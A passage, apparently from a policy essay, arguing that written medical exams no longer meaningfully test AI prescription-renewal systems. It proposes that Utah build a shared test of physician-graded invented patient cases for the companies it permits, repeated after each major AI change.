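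A written exam would not solve this either. Several AI systems have scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, argues that a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark.

Utah could start smaller, with a shared test for the three companies it allows to renew prescriptions. Their lists of medicines probably overlap, so the Office could write several hundred invented cases for the shared drugs, including patients who forget a medicine, misreport a dose or feel well despite a dangerous blood test. Independent physicians would decide the right answer to each case in advance. Every company would take the test, repeat it after each major change to its AI, and then show that the AI performs well with a limited number of real patients. A fourth company that passed could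 receive the same relief without negotiating a new set of safeguards.
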